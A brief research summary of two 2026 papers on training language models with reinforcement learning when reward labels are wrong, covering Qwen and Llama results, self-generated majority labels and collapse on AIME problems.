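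In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the reference answers used for rewards were wrong. A Llama model got worse results at 50%, and so did Qwen on graph problems. Llama fitted the wrong answers to mathematics problems almost as quickly as the right ones. Qwen may be less affected because its own answers rarely match a wrong reference answer, so the error usually withholds a reward without reinforcing a mistake.

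Using the model's own most common answer as the label worked at first, but after the rewards rose sharply, performance fell. This is another case of a corrupted majority, because once most of the model's answers agree on a mistake, the rewards reinforce it.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more discouraging results. With 50% wrong labels, none of five improved training algorithms did better than the standard one, and all did worse than training on clean data. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the performance of the model trained with wrong labels began to collapse after 400 training steps, while the model trained on clean labels kept improving.
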